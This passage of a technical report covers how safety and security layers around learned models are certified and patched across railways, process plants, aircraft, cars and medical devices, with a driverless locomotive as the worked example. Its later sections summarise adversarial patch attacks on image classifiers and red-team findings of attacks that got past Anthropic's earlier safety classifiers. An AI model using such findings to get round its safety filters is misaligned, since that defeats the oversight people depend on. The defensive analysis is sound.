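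The code also has rules for updates that would suit the locomotive. Engineers should verify that an update comes from the genuine supplier, try it on one system before installing it widely, and restore the previous version if it fails. Automatic updates should run only when the system is in a safe state and not operating, such as when the locomotive is stationary and out of service.

### When the flaw is in the frozen code

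All of these designs protect the approved safety software from change, but they help less if that software already contains a flaw an attacker can exploit. Suppose the approved program in an object controller mishandles any command with a text field longer than 64 characters, and an attacker can use this to take control of it.

With the shell, engineers can add a filter rule that discards commands with fields longer than 64 characters. This could take hours instead of months, but if some valid commands need longer fields, the rule will block them too. The filter is even less useful against an attack that consists entirely of ordinary commands in an unusual order. Before anyone discovers the flaw, the allow-list can help only if it already forbids the attacker's message.

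The two-channel design does not solve the problem because both channels run the same safety application. If the malicious command reaches both, they can fail in the same way and agree on a dangerous action. Comparing hashes won't detect an attack that exploits the flaw without altering the stored program, since both copies still match the approved version. The railway could use two independently written applications, but it would have to get both approved, and programmers working from the same specification can make the same mistake.

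HASELNUSS has a similar limitation. Its start-up check can confirm that the approved software is running, but that software contains the flaw. The health monitor might detect an attack in progress, and the intrusion detector might recognise the malicious command, but neither repairs the program. In the mixed design, encryption inside the frozen part might even prevent an outside filter from measuring the length of the text field.

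The frozen part should therefore be as small as possible, and engineers should test it for security flaws before they freeze it. They also need a plan for replacing it. The UK code suggests that the safety case could set out in advance the conditions under which engineers may update the system. The shell can postpone a new safety approval, often for long enough to do it properly, but it cannot always avoid one. If engineers find a serious flaw that no filter can block, they may have to take the locomotive out of service until the authority approves a corrected version.

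### Where the railway rules stand

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, requires engineers to separate safety functions from other functions, as Braband and Schäbe note. According to NPSA, its 2018 edition also requires the safety case to describe how engineers have evaluated and protected against security threats to safety functions. A railway can't meet this requirement by leaving security entirely to a separate department.

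TS 50701, a European technical specification from 2021, covers railway cybersecurity. Braband and Schäbe summarise its approach as separating safety and security as far as possible while coordinating them well. The specification applies ideas from IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, and sets out what security work engineers should do at each stage of a railway system's life.

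An international standard, IEC 63452, is in preparation. The draft (IEC, 2025) covers trains as well as trackside equipment, so it would apply to the locomotive. It includes requirements for security during operation and maintenance, and guidance on how security relates to safety, but it sets no safety requirements and does not constrain the safety case. The standard was still in review according to a Europe's Rail study published in February 2026. Publication is expected at the end of 2026, but that date is unconfirmed. After publication, engineers will still have to justify in their own safety cases why a particular patch needs no new approval.

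*Summary of findings and recommendations from study on modular certification and homologation* (Mayer-Buschmann, Spindler and colleagues, 2026) found that even a small update to railway software may require new certification documents or a new certificate. This is because the documents currently name the exact hardware, operating system, firmware, version and configuration on which the software runs. The problem affects patches to the operating system underneath the safety application, but not a security box placed in front of the computer. The study comes from Europe's Rail, the European Union's railway research partnership, but gives only its contributors' views.

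The study proposes certifying safety applications separately from a shared computing platform, with a standard interface between them. If a platform update does not affect that interface, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The platform's supplier builds and tests the new version.
2. The platform's owner checks it against the requirements of the safety application, for which the application's supplier remains accountable.
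3. They agree on a rollout plan and install the application on one updated platform.
4. They test this installation, update the certification documents and put it into service.
5. For a time, they check that the application gives exactly the same results on the old and new platforms. This period can be shorter if the patch is urgent.
6. The owner updates the remaining installations.

If the update does affect the interface, the supplier also has to validate the safety application on the new platform. The researchers expect this would usually take little effort, but they do not test this assumption. They suggest that a response team with members from all the companies involved handle vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The companies would have to agree beforehand on who watches for such vulnerabilities and who calls the team together.

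Mayer-Buschmann and colleagues report that another Europe's Rail group is still developing requirements and processes to separate security changes from safety changes. No one has yet decided how the partnership's security specifications will enter the next European technical rules for signalling, which Mayer-Buschmann and colleagues expect between 2028 and 2030. They concentrated on trackside equipment and left on-board systems for later work, and Schlehuber and colleagues also excluded trains from their proposal. An operator that wanted to use a security shell on the driverless locomotive would therefore have to develop much of the safety argument on its own and persuade the authority to accept it.

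## How do process plants, aircraft, cars and medical devices divide safety from security?

Process plants, aircraft, cars and medical devices face the same conflict as railways between slow approval and urgent security patches. Each industry has separate documents for safety and security. In some, safety functions must run on separate equipment, while in others engineers need only analyse safety and security separately and compare the results. This difference affects how quickly a security patch can reach a product and how learned models are treated. Most of the rules for learned models are still drafts or guidance.

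### Process plants

A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets. A separate safety instrumented system acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, closing valves or cutting the power. The safety system is a runtime monitor with a fallback, although the control system usually contains no learned model.

The international standard IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) governs these safety systems. Engineers can leave the ordinary control system outside the standard only if they keep it independent enough that its faults cannot compromise the safety functions. In practice, this usually means separate sensors, controllers and valves.

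This independence allows a simple risk calculation. Suppose the pressure in a reactor would exceed its limit once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 200. The expected rate of explosions is then 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year, or one in 2,000 years. But the multiplication holds only if nothing causes both events. An attacker could disable the safety system and then raise the pressure. In 2017, attackers using the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

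IEC 61511 therefore requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that can withstand the risks found. Engineers use the methods in the IEC 62443 series to do this. They divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and connect the zones through conduits, which are communication paths they can guard. Under part 3-2, published in 2020, safety equipment must have its own zone, physically or logically separated from the rest. If engineers cannot separate it, they must treat the combined zone as safety-related. A firewall in the conduit does much the same job as the railway's security shell.

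IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) gives guidance on using IEC 62443 together with IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which IEC 61511 is based. IEC wrote it partly because different documents use the words "safety" and "security" differently. It is a technical report, so plants do not have to follow it. IEC still listed the 2019 edition in its catalogue in July 2026.

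The report's main idea is the "security environment", the area where all relevant security measures are in place and working. Safety engineers assess their functions assuming this environment is effective, and security engineers have to keep it effective. Neither group's measures should undermine the other's. This resembles an interface contract, but "effective" is a much vaguer condition than a delay of at most 0.1 seconds. Plant operators who wanted to update a firewall without reopening the safety analysis would have to add their own numbers to that condition. Because the safety assessment assumes the environment is effective, it also gives no protection figure for when an attacker gets through.

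IEC 61511 requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change to a safety instrumented system and obtain authorisation before making it, then reassess functional safety afterwards. The authorisation normally comes from within the operating company, and the regulator inspects the company's procedures rather than approving each change. This is faster than railway approval but relies more on the operator's judgement.

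The technical report IEC TR 62443-2-3 (2015) describes how patches should reach a plant. The equipment supplier tests each patch with its own product, including patches for other companies' operating systems, and tells operators which ones it approves. The operator then tests the patch on its own configuration and chooses when to install it. A firewall can often be patched within days, but a patch for the safety controller may have to wait for a planned shutdown, which can be years away. Until then, the operator can block attacks on the unpatched flaw with a new rule in the conduit.

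The European Union is turning part of this practice into law for connected products. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from functionality updates where technically feasible. An operator could then fix a vulnerability without accepting new features that need a safety analysis. The fix itself may still need that analysis, because even a security patch can slow a controller down.

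For learned models, the process industry has little binding material of its own. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in software at safety integrity level 2 and above. A newer general document, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), covers three arrangements:

- a learned model inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects equipment under a learned model's control
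- a learned model that helps engineers develop safety functions

The second is the arrangement proposed for the locomotive. In a plant, it would let engineers retrain the controller without modifying the safety system, but the risk might still change, as Terrosi and colleagues found with a simulated car whose monitor stayed the same. Suppose the retrained controller increases production and drives the reactor to its pressure limit once a year instead of once in ten years. With the same safety system, the expected rate of explosions rises to 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 per year, or one in 200 years.

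### Aircraft

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, published in 2011 and known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers assign each program a level from A to E according to how serious its failure could be. A program whose failure could be catastrophic is level A and has to meet 71 objectives, while level D has 26 and level E has none. Programs that share a computer can have different levels if engineers show that the programs cannot interfere with each other. Otherwise, they all have to meet the highest level among them.

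The main document for aircraft security was long DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe). Papageorgiou (2026) gives the newer revision as DO-326B (ED-202B) in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*. Its companion on methods is DO-356A (ED-203A). ER-042 answers common questions about applying these documents in aircraft programmes.

The security process runs alongside the safety process. Security engineers look for ways someone could interfere with the aircraft electronically, and take the severity of each outcome from the safety assessment. For example, if altering a display could mislead the pilots during landing, both teams must give that outcome the same severity. The standards do not require a separate security computer, but manufacturers keep passenger internet access apart from the flight controls because combining them would make both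 safety and security much harder to demonstrate.

Every change to an approved aircraft design needs approval, but not always directly from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and a design organisation with the right authorisation can approve it. A major change generally needs EASA's approval. Under EASA's guidance, a change to the executable code of level A or B software is normally major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified.

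This rule has no general exception for security. If engineers correct even a few lines of the code that reads network messages in a level A program, they change the executable code, so they have to analyse the effects, repeat the relevant verification and obtain approval. The manufacturer then usually issues the new version with a service bulletin, and maintenance staff check that the software is genuine and load it on the ground.

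DO-178C offers one way around this process, which lets an airline change "user-modifiable" software without a new review if the original approval established that no such change can affect the protected part. A security filter with changeable rules does not qualify if a faulty rule could block a message that the safety function needs. To qualify, the designers would first have to make the aircraft safe even if the filter blocked everything.

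EASA's rules for learned models are still proposals. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA accepted comments until 10 March 2026. The specifications would apply first to the aviation domains covered by the EU's AI Act, and EASA could later extend them to others. The trade publication Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the notice as the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI across all aviation sectors. The rulemaking could also change security law, since EASA lists the regulation on managing information security among those it may affect.

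EASA gives technical guidance in a separate concept paper, whose March 2024 edition covers AI that assists people or works with them and includes a chapter on safety risk mitigation. If the evidence about a model's training and explanations leaves too much risk, the applicant should add a layer of protection. One option is to monitor the model's output in real time and switch to a conventional backup when necessary, which is essentially runtime assurance. This supplements the evidence about the model, so an applicant cannot treat the model as untrusted and rely on the monitor alone.

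EASA released a proposed third edition on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and advanced automation in which the human user may be absent. A driverless locomotive would count as this kind of advanced automation if aviation rules applied to it.

In a September 2026 summary for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) lists configuration control and performance monitoring as parts of AI assurance. It also suggests asking applicants, in a single question, how they will detect and manage changes after deployment, including falling performance, shifts in data, cyber threats and misuse. It makes sense for an organisation to consider these together, since a sudden rise in errors could come from fog or from an attacker, but one piece of software does not have to detect both.

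The summary contains a related rule for AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. A tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, they should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. The same reasoning supports certified control, but an aircraft's monitor has to finish the check within a fraction of a second, while an engineer checking a maintenance tool's output may have days.

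The industry is also writing its own process standard for machine learning, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019. It invited comments on a draft of ED-324 until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared in June 2026, still listed it as under development. Another EUROCAE timetable gives the end of 2026 as the target.

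The committee is keeping security in a separate document. EUROCAE plans a report on the information security of AI systems, also for the end of 2026, and one on reinforcement learning for mid-2027. Delseny and colleagues' study of certification similarly excluded cybersecurity, and it considered only models whose training ends before the system enters service. Retraining such a model produces a new version that engineers have to assess. Keeping security separate makes each document manageable, but an attack that exploits the model's ordinary errors concerns both, and the committee will have to make sure that one of them covers it.

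### Cars

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. But a pedestrian detector can miss someone because it is not good enough, even when it has no fault. ISO 21448 (2022) covers that kind of harm. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers deliberate attacks.

ISO 26262 requires vehicle manufacturers to maintain communication channels between their safety and security teams, and ISO/SAE 21434 takes its severity ratings for injuries from ISO 26262. Neither standard requires separate hardware for the two functions, and engineers may run both on the same computer if they can justify it.

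ISO 26262 does, however, give engineers a reason to separate a monitor from a complex controller. It ranks safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can assign a level D requirement entirely to it and develop the controller under ordinary quality management. The required independence concerns faults, so engineers also need a security analysis to show that one malicious message cannot disable both the monitor and the controller.

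Two United Nations regulations add legal requirements in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply them. Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management, and approval for each vehicle type. It must keep looking for new threats after selling the cars, respond to them within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

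UN Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process, again for at most three years. For each update, it has to:

1. Identify the vehicles that will receive the update and check that their hardware and existing software are compatible.
2. Assess whether the update affects a system with type approval, the legal approval for a model of vehicle.
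3. If it does, obtain any new or extended approval before release.
4. Record the decision, the evidence and the new software version.
5. Install the update safely, and make sure that a car can restore its old software or enter a safe state if installation fails.

If an update to a camera that controls automatic emergency braking corrects a weakness in the software that receives network messages, and tests show that braking is unaffected, the manufacturer can document this and release the patch, even wirelessly to cars already on the road. Installing a retrained pedestrian detector changes how an approved braking system behaves, so the manufacturer has to determine whether the approval still covers it and may have to return to the approval authority.

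The authority therefore approves the manufacturer's process for classifying updates and does not examine every patch. This suits urgent security work much better than the railway's procedure does. Its weak point is that the manufacturer may misjudge whether an update affects an approved system. For example, a manufacturer might test only average braking performance and miss that a patch delays the first camera image after start-up. The United States has no equivalent type approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the government can require a recall if it finds a defect.

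ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the newest automotive document on learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which standards bodies can issue faster than a full international standard. It covers faults in AI components as well as outputs that are not good enough, and includes architectural measures such as redundancy and monitoring. Under its guidance, manufacturers should also collect field data after the car's release and check whether their safety argument still holds.

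A monitor can record the situations in which it intervened, but not the hazards it missed. If engineers retrain the network in response, they have to reconsider the evidence for the new version. Even a manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 8800 closely has no general permission to install new models in approved systems, because that specification cannot replace the checks under UN Regulation 156.

### Medical devices

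IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) governs the development of medical software and divides it into three classes. Software belongs to class C if its failure could contribute to death or serious injury, class B if the injury would not be serious, and class A if the failure could not lead to an unacceptable risk. Engineers may take protection outside the software into account, so an independent hardware limiter can lower the class of the program it protects against.

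A single device can contain software of different classes if engineers explain how they segregate the parts. LDRA's *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software* explains that, under the 2015 amendment, the parts don't need separate hardware, and any mechanism that prevents one part from harming another is enough. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, suggests using the same method to contain learned models. The model would run in its own domain, and conventional software would treat all its output as untrusted. A guardian application, which engineers could develop with existing safety methods, would check the output before it reached the patient.

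Suppose an insulin pump has a learned model that chooses the dose and a guardian that permits at most five units an hour. If the model requests nine units, the guardian blocks the excess. If it requests four, the guardian allows them, even though four units could be dangerous for a patient who has not eaten. Stopping the pump is not safe for long either, because some patients need a continuous supply of insulin. A useful guardian would need more information than a fixed limit, and the pump would need a more careful fallback than the locomotive's brakes. LDRA gives no test results for its proposal.

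The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats security risk management as a separate process from safety risk management because failure rates do not predict attacks. The two processes still have to exchange results. A new password screen, for example, could prevent unauthorised changes to a ventilator but delay a doctor in an emergency.

For many devices, a manufacturer needs a new submission to the FDA if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change made only to strengthen security, with no other impact on the software or device, normally needs documentation but no new submission. The manufacturer must still analyse and test the patch to establish that it has no other effect, such as delaying an alarm by two seconds, because the exemption would then not apply.

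This condition serves the same purpose as an interface contract but is stricter, because the FDA's wording allows no other impact. A contract would make it easier to decide on a patch with a small, harmless side effect.

Patching is also a legal duty. Since March 2023, manufacturers applying to market a connected device in the United States have had to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities. They must issue fixes for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and fixes for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. FDA guidance from 2016 says that a manufacturer that learns of a dangerous vulnerability should, within 30 days, tell customers how to reduce the risk and, within 60 days, distribute a tested fix. If it meets these and some other conditions, it can avoid a separate report to the FDA.

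For learned models, the FDA has gone further than the other regulators by allowing manufacturers to obtain approval for future updates in advance. It issued final guidance on these predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the intended changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

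Suppose a manufacturer sells a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. The manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the model on images from those scanners. The plan could specify where the new images come from and require the retrained model to find at least 95 per cent of bleeds in an independent test set, with no more false alarms than before. If the new version meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. If it finds only 94 per cent, or if the manufacturer wants it to detect tumours as well, the plan does not cover the release.

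Repeated testing can undermine such a threshold, just as a planner's retries can defeat a monitor. If the manufacturer keeps training and testing inadequate models, one may eventually pass because its test images happen to be easy. The protocol should therefore count failed attempts and use a stricter threshold when there are many.

A change control plan and runtime assurance rely on different evidence. Wan and colleagues' guarantee covers any model behind the monitor, whereas the FDA's approach requires each new model to pass agreed tests. The plan can include monitoring performance in hospitals, but it need not include a monitor that blocks individual outputs. This suits a diagnostic device, which may have no simple rule for checking an answer and no equivalent of braking. The locomotive could use both methods. The authority could approve a protocol in advance for retraining the obstacle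 detector and testing the network and the monitor together before each release.

### One article for both in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to many industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain them throughout their lives. It covers all three together but addresses accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and permits redundancy such as backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attempts to exploit weaknesses, for example by corrupting the training data or creating inputs that deceive the model.

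A manufacturer could therefore use a safety layer to help meet the fourth paragraph and a security layer to help meet the fifth. The Act does not require the two layers to share a component or an update schedule. But the manufacturer has to show that the whole system complies, so it cannot leave a gap between them. For example, a security filter that discarded half of the camera's images might help the system resist attacks but make it too inaccurate to comply.

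How directly the article applies depends on the product. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk AI in medical devices must comply with the article as well as the medical-device rules. For aircraft, cars and railways, the EU is to incorporate the requirements into each industry's legislation. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA's proposed specifications are part of the response. Some systems in energy and water supply are high-risk because they are safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from this category.

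The Act also requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A security patch that leaves performance intact would normally not count. For models that continue to learn in use, the provider can have specified changes assessed in advance, much as under the FDA's plans.

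The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation.

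### Separate products or separate processes

The table compares the usual arrangement in each industry. The aircraft entries cover the European Union, the car entries cover countries that apply the UN regulations, and the medical device entries cover the United States.

| Industry | Safety and security documents | How safety and security stay apart | What triggers new approval | How a security patch is released |
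|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Safety: IEC 61511. Security: IEC 62443. | Independent safety equipment in its own security zone; joint guidance in IEC TR 63069 | Any modification of the safety system needs the operator's authorisation, usually without case-by-case approval by the regulator | The supplier tests and approves it; the operator tests it and chooses when to install it |
| Aircraft | Safety: DO-178C. Security: DO-326B. | Parallel processes that share severity ratings; isolation where programs share a computer | Every design change; major ones generally go to EASA | As an approved change, usually with a service bulletin |
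| Cars | Safety: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Security: ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155. | Separate processes with required communication; shared hardware is allowed | A change that affects the type approval | The manufacturer releases it through a certified update process under UN Regulation 156 |
| Medical devices | Safety: IEC 62304. Security: US law and FDA guidance. | Separate risk processes; segregation of software is optional | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | The manufacturer tests and releases it, normally without a new submission if it affects only security |

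Process plants come closest to using separate products for safety and security, because the safety system normally has its own equipment and the firewall is outside it. Aircraft and medical-device manufacturers separate the safety and security processes. They can also reduce their work by isolating software, but this separates more critical programs from less critical ones, and a security function may be in either group. The car industry mainly separates the processes and leaves the architecture to the manufacturer.

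Physical separation alone does not make patching fast. A plant can update its firewall quickly but may wait years to patch the safety controller, while a carmaker can patch a shared computer overnight if it assesses the patch and finds no effect on an approved system. For the locomotive, the plant's architecture would keep most security updates away from the monitor, and a certified update process like the carmakers' would let the operator decide on routine patches itself. The operator would still have to agree with the railway authority on which effects, and of what size, would require a patch to go back for approval.

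## What would a separately updated security layer around a learned model contain?

For the locomotive, engineers can sort the protective functions by whether they depend on knowledge of current attacks. Those that do belong in the security layer, because engineers will have to update them as attackers change their methods. Functions that depend only on the brakes, the track and the sensors can stay the same for years, so they belong in the safety layer.

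The braking rule clearly belongs in the safety layer. It compares the length of clear track with the locomotive's stopping distance, which no new kind of attack changes. A detector of manipulated images clearly belongs in the security layer, because engineers build it from the kinds of manipulation they already know and need to update it as new ones appear.

| Function | Why engineers would change it | Layer |
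|---|---|---|
| Braking rule | New brakes or heavier trains | Safety |
| Independent distance sensor (the laser) | A new model of sensor | Safety |
| Fallback (braking to a stop) | New brakes | Safety |
| Camera authentication | A stolen key or a weakened algorithm | Security |
| Integrity check on the network's weights | A new way to tamper with files, or a retrained network | Security |
| Message filter | A newly discovered exploit | Security |
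| Detector of manipulated images | A new kind of manipulation | Security |

Authentication and integrity checks are harder to assign to one layer. A good authentication algorithm can last for decades, but keys leak, and the software that handles them needs patches. To check the network's weights (its numerical parameters), the computer hashes the stored file and compares the result with a reference value signed by the developers. The calculation hardly ever changes, but the reference value changes with every retraining. If the reference value were in the safety layer, each new network would need fresh safety approval, which the two-layer design is supposed to avoid. The simple checksum in the example by Lin and colleagues can stay in the safety layer because it guards against electrical noise, which does not adapt as an attacker would.

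Engineers can cross-check the design by assuming that a security function has failed completely and asking whether the braking rule still works. If an attacker replaces the weights unnoticed, the network may propose full speed towards a wagon, but the laser still measures the distance and the monitor still brakes. Forged laser data would defeat the braking rule, so engineers cannot rely entirely on a layer that changes every week to authenticate the laser.

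### An interface contract with numbers

If the laser and the brakes have their own wiring, the security layer cannot delay them. Suppose instead that the laser's data share a network with other equipment and pass through the message filter. Under the contract, the filter may add up to 0.2 seconds to the half-second delay in the earlier calculation. At 10 m/s the locomotive then travels at most another 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres, so its stopping distance grows from 55 to as much as 57 metres.

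The safety case must use 57 metres from the start, even if the first version of the filter takes only 0.02 seconds. Otherwise, the first slower update would reopen the safety case. The locomotive will therefore always brake slightly earlier than necessary, which hardly matters in a shunting yard.

A contract for the locomotive might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a real operator would have to derive its own from its brakes and traffic.

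| Item | Limit on the security layer | What the safety layer does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of a laser scan | 0.2 seconds | Brakes |
| Availability | 99.9% of operating time, with at most one interruption per shift | Brakes during the interruption |
| Laser scans wrongly blocked | 1 in 10,000, and never two in a row | Brakes after the second |
| Stop commands wrongly blocked | None in a test of every type of command | Notices the gap in the message numbers and brakes |
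| Message format | Units, field lengths and numbering as approved | Rejects the message and brakes |

The right-hand column matters most. The safety layer enforces the limits itself, so a bad update stops the locomotive instead of silently invalidating the braking calculation.

An availability of 99.9 per cent allows about 29 seconds of downtime in an eight-hour shift. The contract also limits the number of interruptions, because 29 separate one-second interruptions would stop the locomotive 29 times, while a single 29-second restart would stop it once.

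The limit on blocked scans needs a similar addition. Of the 288,000 scans in a shift, the filter may wrongly block about 29. One missing scan does no harm if the next arrives within the 0.2 seconds, but two in a row trigger a stop. Such a stop would happen about once in 350 shifts if the errors were independent, but successive scans are nearly identical, so a filter that wrongly blocks one will probably block the next.

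If a new filter blocks none of 30,000 valid scans, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, again assuming independent errors. The laser produces that many scans in 50 minutes, so the test is quick. Engineers would still have to repeat it in rain, in snow and at different speeds, because a filter that makes no errors on a dry afternoon can still fail on unusual data.

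### Releasing an update and taking it back

Before an update takes effect, engineers can run the new filter in a shadow phase, as they would a retrained network, and record what it would have blocked. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They ran the filter on live traffic throughout December 2025 to measure how often it would refuse real users' requests.

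For the locomotive, a few days of shadow operation would show whether the new filter meets the contract. The operator could then install it on one locomotive before updating the others. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the operator can shorten these stages to hours. This is a reasonable risk because the safety layer limits the effect of most mistakes in the update to needless stops.

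If the update proves faulty, restoring the previous version also restores the weakness that the update fixed. The operator may then have to compensate, for example by disconnecting remote access until a corrected update is ready. An attacker might provoke a rollback to exploit the old weakness, so the locomotive should accept a rollback only from an authenticated source and only while standing still.

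Engineers have to install some updates together. For example, if they install a retrained network without its new reference value, the integrity check will reject the network as tampered with.

### Why the security layer may restrict but not overrule

The security layer may reject an image, lower the speed limit, cut a remote connection or send the safety layer a braking request. It may not release the brakes, raise a limit or cancel a stop. The safety layer can enforce this by always using the lower of its own speed limit and the security layer's. If its own limit is 10 m/s and the security layer requests 4 m/s, the locomotive may travel at up to 4 m/s. If an attacker has taken over the security layer and requests 15 m/s, the limit stays at 10 m/s.

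The security layer changes often and handles messages from outside, so it is more likely than the safety layer to contain a new bug or be compromised by an attacker. If it can only restrict movement, neither a bug nor a compromise in it can make the locomotive drive when the safety layer would stop it. Wan and colleagues use the same reasoning when they let a model remove actions from a safe set but not add any.

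Even if attackers keep triggering the brakes with forged obstacles, it is safer to have a person check the track and release the brakes than to let security software cancel the stop. If the software could cancel stops it judged to be false, anyone who took it over could cancel a genuine stop too.

The rule has to apply to movement, not messages, because a filter that discards an emergency stop command restricts communication but lets the locomotive keep moving. Restricting movement can also do harm, since an attacker who controls the security layer could paralyse the yard or stop a locomotive on a level crossing. The safety case therefore has to cover a stop at any point on the route.

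### Where the railway pattern stops working

A railway message filter works well because a signal or a set of points accepts only a short list of commands. Camera images have no such list. Any combination of pixel values in the right format is a valid image, so an attacker can change the scene in front of the camera without breaking into the channel.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) demonstrated this with a printed patch that is more salient to image classifiers than the real objects beside it. Someone can make such a patch without knowing the lighting, the camera angle, the type of classifier or what else is in the scene. Others could then download and print it.

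Suppose someone sticks a patch on a parked wagon and the locomotive's network no longer recognises the wagon. Authentication succeeds because the image comes from the camera. The integrity check succeeds because nobody has altered the weights, and the message filter passes the image because it is correctly formatted. Of the four security functions, only the detector of manipulated images could catch the attack.

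The two-channel railway design does not help either. If the sealed and patchable channels run the same network on the same image, both miss the wagon, and the voter receives two matching requests to drive on. Using two different networks may not be enough, because one adversarial patch can fool several kinds of classifier. The second channel needs a different kind of sensor. Paper stuck on a wagon does not change the distance the laser measures, so the braking rule still works.

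It is unclear how serious this threat is in practice. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested patches placed in a desert landscape against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. The attacks were far harder to carry out than in earlier work, and the researchers suggest people may be overstating the danger. A locomotive's camera is probably easier to attack, because it sees objects from close up and passes the same places every day.

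Researchers have developed detectors for such patches, including *SpaNN* (2025), which looks for several patches in the same image and was partly funded by the KTH Railway Group in Stockholm. However, attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated many published detectors. A patch detector is therefore useful if engineers keep improving it, but the safety case should not rely on it.

### Filters around a language model

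A similar problem arises with language models, which generate text in response to a request. A harmful request is ordinary text in a valid format, and no list can contain every acceptable sentence. Companies therefore check requests and answers for harm with smaller learned models called classifiers, which belong to the security layer.

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked requests and answers separately. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic trains such classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of what is allowed and forbidden. It can therefore respond to a new attack by adding examples and retraining the classifier, without changing the language model.

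Later tests showed why the security layer needs to be updated. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that got past the original design, partly because neither of its two classifiers saw the whole conversation. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This used 50 per cent more compute, so they put a small classifier in front, which passed only about 10 per cent of the traffic to the larger one.

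In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. It computes a weighted sum of activations that the language model already calculates, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found by testers | Live traffic refused |
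|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing cost is large. The improvement in security is less certain, because testers found so few weaknesses. At the two-classifier version's rate, they would have found 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The fall in refusals is also modest when measured against the paper's own version of the original design, which refused 0.073 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for the new system. The paper reports a larger fall because it uses the 0.38 per cent published in 2025 as its baseline.

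A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is good for a chatbot, where a user can rephrase a question. If the locomotive's image detector checked ten images a second and wrongly rejected 0.05 per cent of them, it would wrongly reject 144 every shift. A single alarm should therefore trigger a mild response, such as waiting for the next image, and only repeated alarms should slow or stop the locomotive.

Like other activation monitors, the probe is tied to one model, so it makes the security layer less separate than an external classifier would. But errors were more independent between the probe and the external classifier than between two external classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

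### One model under two names

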